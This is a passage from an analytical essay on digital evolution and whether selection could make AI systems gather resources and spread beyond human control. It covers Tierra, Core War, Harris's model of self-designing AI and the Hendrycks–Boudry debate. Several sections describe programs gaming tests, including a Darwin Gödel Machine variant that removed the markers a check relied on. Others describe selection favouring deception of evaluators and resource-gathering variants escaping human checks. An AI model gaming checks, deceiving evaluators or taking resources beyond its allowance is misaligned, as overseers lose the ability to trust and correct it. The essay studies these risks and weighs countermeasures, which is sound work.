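|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program's length apart. Interaction beat the crudest random search, but a random search with a better mix of bytes needed far fewer attempts. Small mutations also beat interaction when they drew on the best mix. Similarly, *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by randomly searching programs written in the language Lisp.

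Takeover still required interaction, since a program cannot overwrite another without interacting with it. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the interactions that assembled longer strings from previously copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over the soup. Discovery and spread are therefore separate conditions, as the five premises assume. Discovery can depend largely on how many programs the search tries and how common suitable ones are among them.

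### Core War and competing neural networks

Recent systems add language models and neural networks to these worlds, though several also bring back a set objective. One uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight for control of a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can write a fatal instruction in front of an opponent, copy itself to new places or search the memory for enemies.

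In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify warriors. Their fitness function divides a fixed number of points equally among the survivors at each step, so in a two-warrior battle, a warrior that eliminates its opponent then earns twice as many points per step. This rewards survival and the removal of rivals directly, whereas in Tierra these mattered only through their effect on copying.

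The researchers first evolved warriors against one human-written opponent at a time. For 96.3% of the 294 opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or drew, but the average evolved warrior did so against only 27.9%. They then ran the search in rounds, requiring each new warrior to beat all the previous winners. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents not used in the search. Warriors from separate runs also became more similar in performance, but not in code.

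Core War programs selected against a growing collection of opponents developed behaviour that also worked against new ones, while those selected against one opponent developed narrow tricks. The programs that did best on average started many parallel threads, which helped because an opponent has to stop every thread to win. Among programs with few threads, those that used more of the memory tended to do better. All the new opponents were also Core War programs, so we cannot tell from these results whether the behaviour would be useful elsewhere.

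Neural cellular automata are grids in which small neural networks update each cell according to its neighbours. *Petri Dish NCA* (Zhang, Risi and Darlow, 2025) puts up to 15 networks on one grid. Each network attacks and defends territory, and is trained continuously to hold more. Some pairs of networks grew and shrank together, which the researchers interpret as a sign of cooperation. Because the networks are explicitly trained to grow, the experiment shows what competition for territory can produce, but not that a drive to expand arises by itself.

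The system in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) is closer to Tierra. Each living cell has its own tiny network with 44 adjustable numbers, and there is no task or training. A network persists by being copied, with random changes, into a neighbouring cell. In 20 of 24 long runs, the population maintained itself for the full 1,000 generations. The networks formed groups that coexisted, competed or came to dominate the grid. The only resource a network can gain is more cells, so the competition is simpler than in Tierra.

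### Why the programs stayed inside

None of these programs took over anything outside its simulated world. Ray warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could produce something like a virus, which would be hard to eradicate because its code would keep changing. He therefore ran Tierra on a simulated computer, where the creatures are only data to the real machine. A hyper-parasite can seize a simulated processor, but no Tierran instruction opens a file or a network connection. Core War has the same protection.

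These experiments therefore don't support the idea that an evolved program would escape, but they also don't rule out that evolution would use a way out if a world had one. The circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers suggest that evolution might use one.

Ray had another reason to doubt that evolution would get far on real machines: almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. He therefore designed a language in which more changes would leave a working program. Later results weaken his argument a little, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also saw self-copiers arise in emulators that used the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. But both chips are old and simple, and the first appearance of copying is a much smaller step than the long evolution Ray had in mind.

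### Whether digital evolution keeps going

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful forms without a fixed objective. Life on Earth is the usual example. Researchers have long disagreed about whether any digital world has achieved this, and the answer affects how much we can learn from these experiments about the later premises. A program can start taking a neighbour's processor time after only a few of its instructions change. A program that could obtain resources in many unfamiliar settings would have to be far more capable, and evolution could produce one from simple programs only if it continued for a very long time.

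Ray argued that Tierra was open-ended because each new kind of program becomes part of the environment of all the others. He compared this to the first alga that engulfed other algae. Before then, an alga's success had depended only on how efficiently it used light and nutrients, but now it also depended on how hard the alga was to eat. In Tierra, parasites made resistance useful, which in turn made it useful for parasites to overcome that resistance. If every adaptation creates openings for further ones, evolution need not stop. The sequence from parasites to hyper-parasites to cooperating groups and their cheats is good evidence for this, since Ray programmed none of it.

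Ray's longest runs are less encouraging. When programs received processor time in proportion to their length, those of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million more. The dominant sizes kept changing within that range, but Ray never saw them move far outside it, in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. Some populations died out, apparently because their programs had grown so long that nearly every copy contained a harmful error. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting".

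More recent worlds have similar problems. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that populations in Petri Dish NCA often freeze, dissolve into noise or end with one network holding the whole grid. They call sustained, open-ended complexity a fundamental unsolved challenge. To address it, they apply population-based training, the method Krueger and colleagues tested, to whole worlds. They score each world by how much it differs from past worlds and from the others running at the time. This produced travelling waves, moving shapes with stable boundaries, and clusters that sent out groups of cells to colonise distant parts of the grid. Berdica and colleagues regard this continuing variety as a hallmark of true open-endedness.

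Whether the system is open-ended depends partly on the definition. If open-endedness means a continuing supply of new patterns, the system has a reasonable claim to it. The claim is weaker if the novelty has to come from the competition itself, because the system's outer loop rewards novelty and removes worlds that stop changing. Patterns that look different also aren't necessarily more capable. The evidence so far shows that digital worlds can produce several rounds of new adaptations, but nobody has shown one that keeps accumulating abilities as life on Earth has.

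These worlds may stall because they contain little to discover. Tierra has only memory, processor time and other programs. They may also stall because mutation is blind and rarely improves a long program. Kumar and colleagues point out that when most random changes break a program, having a language model make the changes can speed up a search by orders of magnitude. Even so, their warriors' behaviour changed less and less over the rounds. Kumar's team expected some of this slowdown, since each new opponent made up a smaller share of those a warrior had to beat. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will ever spread by open competition of this kind, but any that did would start with far more ability than Ray's 80-instruction program and have access to a much richer environment. The stalling of small digital worlds is therefore weak evidence that such systems would stall too.

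## How a resource-gathering variant spreads: the mathematics of selection

For the argument to hold, a search must find a variant that gathers resources, and that variant must then multiply, even though people may be trying to stop it. Biologists have studied the mathematics of such takeovers for a century, and the simplest case involves only two types.

### A small advantage and an imperfect check

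Suppose that one program in 1,000 gathers extra resources and leaves an average of 1.1 copies per generation, while the others leave 1.0. The ratio of resource-gatherers to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 10% each generation.

| Generation | Share of resource-gatherers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 10.5% |
| 73 | 51% |
| 100 | 93% |

The variant reaches half the population after about 73 generations, but it remains rare for much of that time.

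Suppose people find and delete a fraction d of the resource-gatherers each generation. Their odds are then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d), so they decline if d is greater than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Deleting 5% only slows their spread, which takes about 157 generations instead of 73. Deleting 10% makes them decline, though their odds take about 69 generations to halve.

A check can therefore work without being thorough if the variant's advantage is small. If the variant left twice as many copies as its rivals, people would have to catch more than half of its copies each generation, and if it left ten times as many, more than 90%. The calculation also assumes that d stays constant, but in Ofria's experiment it changed because the organisms evolved to pass the test meant to remove them.

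Luck matters too when a variant is new. While it is rare, its copies hardly ever compete with one another, so each copy's descendants can be treated as a separate family tree. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher used this simplification in 1922. According to *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, a single copy with a small advantage s eventually takes over with a probability of about 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With an advantage of 0.1 and a variance of about 1, the formula gives roughly 20%. The true figure is a little lower, because the formula overstates the chance as the advantage grows. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* confirmed this by simulating each case 200,000 times.

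A single new resource-gatherer would therefore probably die out even without a check. But if the search produced such a variant ten times independently, the chance that at least one line survived would be almost 90%. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that once a variant is common enough, luck matters little and the simple calculation works well. Luck also matters less in evolutionary algorithms that always keep their top scorers.

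### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Most populations contain more than two types, and offspring often differ from their parents. The Price equation, named after George Price, covers these cases too. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable feature of a program, such as how much memory it uses. The program's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference between a parent's z and the average z of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if programs with more of the feature tend to leave more copies.

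Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) is 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring. In the two-type example, z is 1 for a resource-gatherer and 0 for an ordinary program. If each type makes up half the population, the selection term is 0.024, so the resource-gatherers' share rises by 2.4 percentage points in one generation. But if a fifth of their offspring fail to inherit the behaviour, the transmission term is −0.105, and their share falls by about 8 points even though selection still favours the behaviour.

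Only parents that leave offspring affect the transmission term. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who never reproduce, but whose offspring would differ greatly from them. Similarly, a program that would design terrible successors does not harm later generations if nobody runs those successors.

The equation is true by definition and does not predict anything. Critics have compared it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is useful because it gives a general definition of selection. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the equation can't be applied repeatedly to forecast many generations, because it tracks only averages and the next step depends on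 the full distribution of the population. The equation does show that selection for resource-gathering requires programs to differ in how much they gather, and those that gather more to tend to leave more copies. If people remove either condition, selection for the behaviour stops.

If z is fitness itself, f, the equation becomes:

change in average f = Var(f) / average f + transmission term

Var(f) is the variance of fitness, which is never negative. If offspring are identical to their parents, the transmission term is zero, so average fitness rises until every member of the population is as fit as the fittest member was at the start. In the two-type example, average fitness rises from 1.05 to about 1.052 in the generation after the resource-gatherers reach half the population.

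This result is usually called Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, but Fisher's own claim was narrower. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) explains that Fisher counted only the change in average fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies, holding each gene's average effect on fitness constant. In 1941 Fisher protested that he had never written about how average fitness evolves.

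The part he set aside could be large for resource-gathering, because a program that succeeds by taking its neighbours' memory will have fewer neighbours to take from as it spreads. Selection could favour the program at every step without raising average fitness.

### Why average fitness need not rise

Average fitness can also stall or fall because offspring differ from their parents. In biology most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so selection pushes the average up while mutation pulls it down. The fittest type may not even win. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with fitness as a landscape in which each design has a position and its height is its fitness. A population on a tall, narrow peak loses many of its offspring down the sides, while one on a low, broad peak keeps most of them. If two numbers describe each design,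 a population on a peak of height H grows each generation by a factor of:

H × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

Here ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a factor of about 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide gives about 0.90, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. The useless code that filled some evolved programs similarly protected their offspring from harmful mutations.

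Language models that rewrite programs, or AI systems that design their successors, could change far more in one generation than a mutation does. Offspring might have little in common with their parents, so the transmission term, whether positive or negative, could easily outweigh the selection term. Fisher's theorem would then be of little use for predicting where the population is heading.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

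Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a model for this case that places programs on an infinite branching tree. Each program is a point, and branches lead from it to the successors it might design. A line of descent never returns to an earlier point, whereas biological models often let a population move back and forth among a fixed set of types.

Two quantities determine how a variant spreads. The design kernel, Q, gives the probability that a program proposes each possible successor. People do not control Q, because the program's code determines what it proposes when run on a given machine. Fitness, f, is the amount of computing resource people choose to allocate to a program's descendants for each unit the program has. If a program has 10 units and a fitness of 2, its descendants receive 20. If it proposes successor X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3,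 X receives 14 units and Y receives 6.

People could base f on how well a program performs on assigned tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

This model does not guarantee progress. If every program designs exactly one successor, which is slightly less fit than its parent, people have no alternative to fund, so average fitness falls in every generation and may approach zero. A temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design, so an AI system could design worse successors even though this might seem unlikely.

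Long-run success therefore depends on a program's whole line of descent. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation. If Z(t) is the total resource that a program's descendants hold after t generations, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is the limit of the t-th root of Z(t) as t grows.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's lineage has 3 units after every generation, while B's has 1, 2, 4 and then 8. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2, and B's descendants soon make up nearly the whole population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to estimate a quantity similar to the lineage exponent from limited data.

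A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Such a branch can flourish for many generations first, so how common a program is now is weak evidence of its long-run success.

### Locked copies and the highest reachable fitness

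Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness does rise. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness, f*. This minimum can be low, for example only 0.2 if η is 0.1 and f* is 2. Average fitness can also keep rising and falling.

The stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. It is like an old version that engineers keep running while newer versions change.

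If there is also an upper limit on fitness, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to it. To see why programs with fitness above 1.9 take over when f* is 2, suppose η is 0.1. Any unlocked program with fitness above 1.9 gives at least a tenth of its descendants' resources to locked copies of itself, so the remainder grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. But some program with fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, is reachable, and its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.95 in every generation. The fit locked copies therefore outgrow everything else. The same reasoning works for any threshold below f*.

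The theorem describes an infinitely long run and does not show how long the takeover will take. It also assumes that a locked copy's fitness never changes. This assumption might not hold if the copy's fitness depended on its rivals, as it did in Tierra when hosts evolved resistance to parasites.

The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without one, a new unlocked program could be so much fitter than its predecessors that its descendants vastly outnumbered all the older locked copies. A tenth of its offspring might be locked copies and another tenth even fitter programs, while the other 80% had zero fitness. If those fitter programs repeated this pattern on a much larger scale each time, nearly 80% of the population could have zero fitness in every generation, while average fitness became enormous. Harris does not know whether average fitness must then eventually stay high or could keep falling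 back. He suggests that bounded fitness may make the evolution of self-designing AI safer. People could bound it by limiting how much computing they allocate to any program's descendants.

### High fitness and bad outcomes

Fitness in this model measures what people reward, which may not be what they need. Harris therefore gives each program a separate utility, its value to people, and allows programs of the same fitness to differ in utility. If average utility varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, then under η-locking with bounded fitness the expected utility of the population converges to the average utility of programs at f*. That average is high only if the fittest programs are useful, and the population will converge on programs that fool the test if that is how programs reach f*.

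The result also fails if a single program can cause unlimited harm. The share of badly unfit programs may shrink towards zero, but a large population would still contain some, and one might be enough to cause that harm. In Harris's example, any program with zero fitness counts as infinitely harmful, so even a slight chance of one makes the expected outcome infinitely bad.

He then asks what happens if people reward programs for seeming useful. In this version, each program has two independent parts, its capability and its way of deceiving evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values.

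Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest population at maximum capability has a fitness of 10, but the highest reachable fitness is 12, and a population can average close to 12 only if capability and deception are both near their maximums. Selection pushes deception to its limit even though deception contributes much less than capability. "Deception" here means whatever makes evaluators overrate a program, whether or not the program intends to deceive.

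Harris's result depends heavily on the assumption that the two contributions simply add up, which ignores the possibility that evaluators catch deceptive programs. If they caught a fully deceptive program one time in five and cut its fitness to zero, its average fitness would be 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, and honest programs, with a fitness of 10, would outgrow it. The result is best read as a warning about deception that goes unpunished.

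The proof does not depend on the second part being deception. Suppose a habit of using extra memory raised a program's score regardless of its underlying capability, and people allocated more resources to it as a result. By the same mathematics, selection would push that habit to its limit. Resource-gathering could therefore eventually spread even if it made only a minor contribution to a program's fitness, provided nothing else offset that contribution.

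Harris suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He acknowledges that programs could still game such criteria, but thinks the change would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators. That would be useful, since people find it hard to correct a system that misleads them. The remedy helps less with resource-gathering, because evolved programs have repeatedly exploited automated tests. Ofria's test even selected for something close to deception, although it was automated.

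The programs in Harris's model cannot communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. They also cannot combine code from two lineages, though in practice engineers and AI systems reuse code constantly. The most important simplification for resource-gathering is that people alone decide how many resources each program receives.

### When a program gains resources for itself

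For illustration, we can relax that assumption by setting f = h + r, where h is the fitness from resources people grant and r is the fitness from resources the program gains for itself. For the programs AlphaEvolve produces, r is zero because they don't control the computing they save. The cache policies that exceeded their memory budgets also spread through h, because they depended on the search to copy them.

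Suppose the variant's rivals have h = 1 and r = 0, so their fitness is 1. If the variant has h = 1 and r = 0.1, its fitness is 1.1, as in the two-type example. People who want to stop the variant can reduce its h. The table shows how much they must reduce it for different values of r, and what happens if they cut it to zero when the variant makes up half the population.

| r | The variant declines if h is below | Result of cutting h to zero |
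|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Falls to about 1% in 2 generations |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Falls to about 1% in 9 generations |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Falls to about 1% in 44 generations |
| 1.2 | No value is low enough | Rises to 99% in 26 generations |

People can stop the variant by cutting h, the support they give it, only while r is less than its rivals' fitness, and this works more slowly as r approaches 1. Once r exceeds its rivals' fitness, the variant spreads even without their support.

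This control could disappear quickly if r grows. Suppose the variant starts as one program in 1,000 with h = 1 and r = 0.1, and r grows by 10% per generation. After 15 generations the variant still makes up less than 2% of the population, and people could stop it by cutting h. After 25 generations it makes up nearly three-quarters, and r has passed 1. That would leave people about ten generations to notice the variant and act.

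With r = 1.2 and h = 0, people could still make the variant decline by deleting more than about 17% of its copies each generation. They could also lower r directly by closing the accounts or network connections that the variant uses. Or they could give its rivals more resources. If the rivals had a fitness of 1.5 and the variant 1.2, the variant's share of the population would shrink. But if each of its copies left 1.2 successors, its numbers would still grow by 20% per generation.

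The threshold also drops if the variant takes its resources from its rivals. If this lowered their fitness from 1 to 0.7, the variant could spread without any support from people with an r of only 0.8. How much r an AI system could gain is an empirical question.

### How learning and self-direction change the speed

The two-type calculation assumes that a behaviour spreads only when its carriers leave more copies. AI systems might also learn a behaviour and pass it on, or deliberately search for improvements to themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adapts in these three cases.

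In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those whose choice matches the state of the environment reproduce. Everyone faces the same state, so a lineage that always chooses the same action eventually dies out. The fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Lo and Zhao measure the cost of any other division by how much it reduces the lineage's growth rate. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction b of the lineage chooses it, the reduction is:

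p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

At the start, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still have the old one, which gives them a growth rate 0.081 lower.

In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the poorly adapted one. In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns and passes on what it learns. In the main example, this learning closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour each generation. In agent-directed evolution, the lineage also creates several variants of its own behaviour each generation, and each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. The agent decides how many variants to create. An outside evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

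The table shows how many generations the population's growth shortfall takes to fall to a given fraction of its initial value, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Remaining shortfall | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a very rare lineage to become common. Lo and Zhao call this wait the seed penalty, and it can be arbitrarily long if the adapted lineage is rare enough. The other two mechanisms have no such penalty, since the majority can improve without being replaced. Extra variants help less and less in this example, because none can close more than half the gap.

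In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. If learning closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reduce the shortfall to 1%, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. The model also assumes that every learning step and every variant moves towards the target, whereas much of the effort in a real search goes into finding out which changes help. A generation may also take longer if the agent has to test its variants one after another. The figures therefore illustrate how much difference the mechanism can make, but they don't measure how fast any existing AI system adapts.

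Learning would also make a resource-gathering behaviour harder to remove. In the two-type example, suppose people delete 20% of the resource-gatherers each generation, which is more than enough to eliminate them under Darwinian evolution. If 1% of the ordinary programs' offspring learn the behaviour each generation, resource-gatherers settle at about 8% of the population instead of disappearing. To eliminate the behaviour, people would have to change whatever makes programs learn it.

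Lo and Zhao also consider what happens if the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent approaches the wrong target just as fast as it would the right one, and creating more variants gets it there sooner. It keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true shortfall never disappears. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that gamed the check for invented tool results by removing the markers the check relied on.

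In their model the population eventually recovers, because reproduction depends on real success and a lineage with the right behaviour has been present from the start. But recovery can be very slow. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, with one variant per generation and the other numbers unchanged. In the long run, the agent's shortfall as measured by the evaluator falls tenfold about every 3 generations, while the population's true shortfall falls tenfold only about every 226. If the same mistaken evaluator also determined which lineages reproduced, as it does in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, selection would not correct the error.

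## Whether people or open competition will select AI systems

A program that gathers resources can spread because people choose to copy and run it (h in the calculation above) or because it gains enough resources to copy itself (r). The premise about spread therefore depends on whether people or open competition will select AI systems.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels named the two possibilities in a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In a breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and which systems to copy. In an ecosystem setting, systems spread by persisting and copying themselves, without people choosing among them. AlphaEvolve works in a breeder setting, since customers write the evaluator and decide what to deploy. Tierra was an ecosystem setting, although Ray had sealed it inside a simulated computer.

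A market falls between selection by people and open competition. Suppose several companies sell programming agents. Each company decides what to release and each customer decides what to buy, so people make every choice that leads to another copy. But nobody chooses the overall result. If customers prefer the fastest agent, and the fastest agents are the ones that take the most capacity on shared servers, the market will fill with agents that crowd the servers, even if every customer dislikes the crowding. Much of the disagreement about AI and evolution is about whether such a market is more like selective breeding or natural selection.

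### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection through open competition may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He supports the first claim with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection.

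1. Variation: individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different jobs.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before.
3. Differential fitness: some variants propagate more than others. Customers adopt some products and drop others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

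These conditions are close to what the Price equation requires for selection on a trait. None of them involves genes or reproduction, and ordinary software meets them. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks adds an argument about competition between developers, because meeting the conditions does not show that people will lose control of the process. He argues that companies will hand more work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster. People will check the results carefully at first, then less as months pass without an error. Later they will give the agents open-ended goals, along with bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire, so that the agents can pursue those goals. A company that refuses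 will lose to one that does not. In this scenario agents gain resources largely because people hand them over, so h accounts for most of the gain at the beginning.

The second claim depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, he compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so it will generally do better. This holds only if breaking the law is profitable. If an offence earns $10, and the authorities catch one offence in 20 and fine the owner $300, each offence loses $5 on average. Governments can therefore change the advantage of a weakly constrained agent.

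The definition is also very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly too. Competition may well favour selfish systems in this sense, but many of them would be doing exactly what their owners asked. This alone does not show that they would also deceive people or resist being switched off. Hendrycks's further reason for expecting this is that deception and power help an agent succeed at whatever its owner rewards.

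### Domestication

In their 2025 paper *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think this tells us very little. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, so both dog breeding and wolf evolution meet them.

Boudry and Friederich separate such cases using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. This places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how accurately it copies, how smoothly fitness changes from one design to the next, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations in one region of the space are full, or "paradigmatic", cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation.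 They think AI development differs from the paradigmatic cases in four main ways.

| Dimension | Full Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Developers borrow ideas across companies and generations |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of changes | Blind mutation | Largely people who can partly predict the effects |
| Selection | Whatever survives and reproduces | People's criteria |

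The first three differences make evolution harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning and deliberate redesign could make a population adapt many times faster than Darwinian selection. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last difference, because it determines what selection favours.

Boudry and Friederich consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, since people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. AI systems are also domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions midway, by using the minimal definition of natural selection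 to show that it applies to AI and then drawing conclusions that follow only from blind selection.

Hendrycks's argument does have this gap, but AI could still be dangerous if people controlled its selection. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich say that an army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction. Under domestication, the result depends on what breeders reward. For the premise about spread, the important case is when breeders reward resource-gathering without knowing it. The programs that exceeded their cache budgets spread this way, even though people completely controlled the search.

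Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand much less about how it works. AI failures may also be harder to notice. A plane crash is public and investigators can usually trace its cause, but an agent that quietly takes more than its share of a company's servers may never cause anything that looks like an accident.

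An AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to pretend, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer for an AI that plans, but it does not cover Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to evade his test without wanting anything. Boudry and Friederich also argue that such a trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Ofria did respond to his organisms' evasion, but he needed three attempts to do so effectively.

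### The exchange in PNAS

In a paper published in the journal PNAS on 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that current work on AI agents could soon produce "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. They suggest that evolvability may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, since an organism does not need to be clever to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* had earlier made a similar point about physical robots, which might do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence.

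The April paper also argues that because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need. It recommends that people keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry answered in July with a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which condensed his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. In the essay, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks the April paper exaggerates how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, and appealed to the precautionary principle. On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepted the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but asked how a regulator would recognise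 when one becomes the other. Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?* on his own site.

### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers breed cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the animal or plant escape human control. The April paper argues that AI is different because developers select it for cognitive ability, and people control other species mainly by being cleverer. Breeding AI for intelligence would therefore reduce the advantage that lets people control it.

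Boudry replies with the example of chess programs, which people have selected for strength for decades. The programs now easily beat every grandmaster but have not become harder to control. He argues that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape, and that such a desire would arise only if someone programmed it or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess program can affect its score only by moving pieces, while a programming agent has many ways to affect its score. Boudry is right that intelligence does not create a motive, but selection can favour unwanted behaviours without one, and a more able agent can find more such behaviours that raise its score. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders likewise had to be fairly accurate before selection favoured changing their audience.

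Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks could easily pass, and if it handled a million tasks a day, it would fail about 500 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

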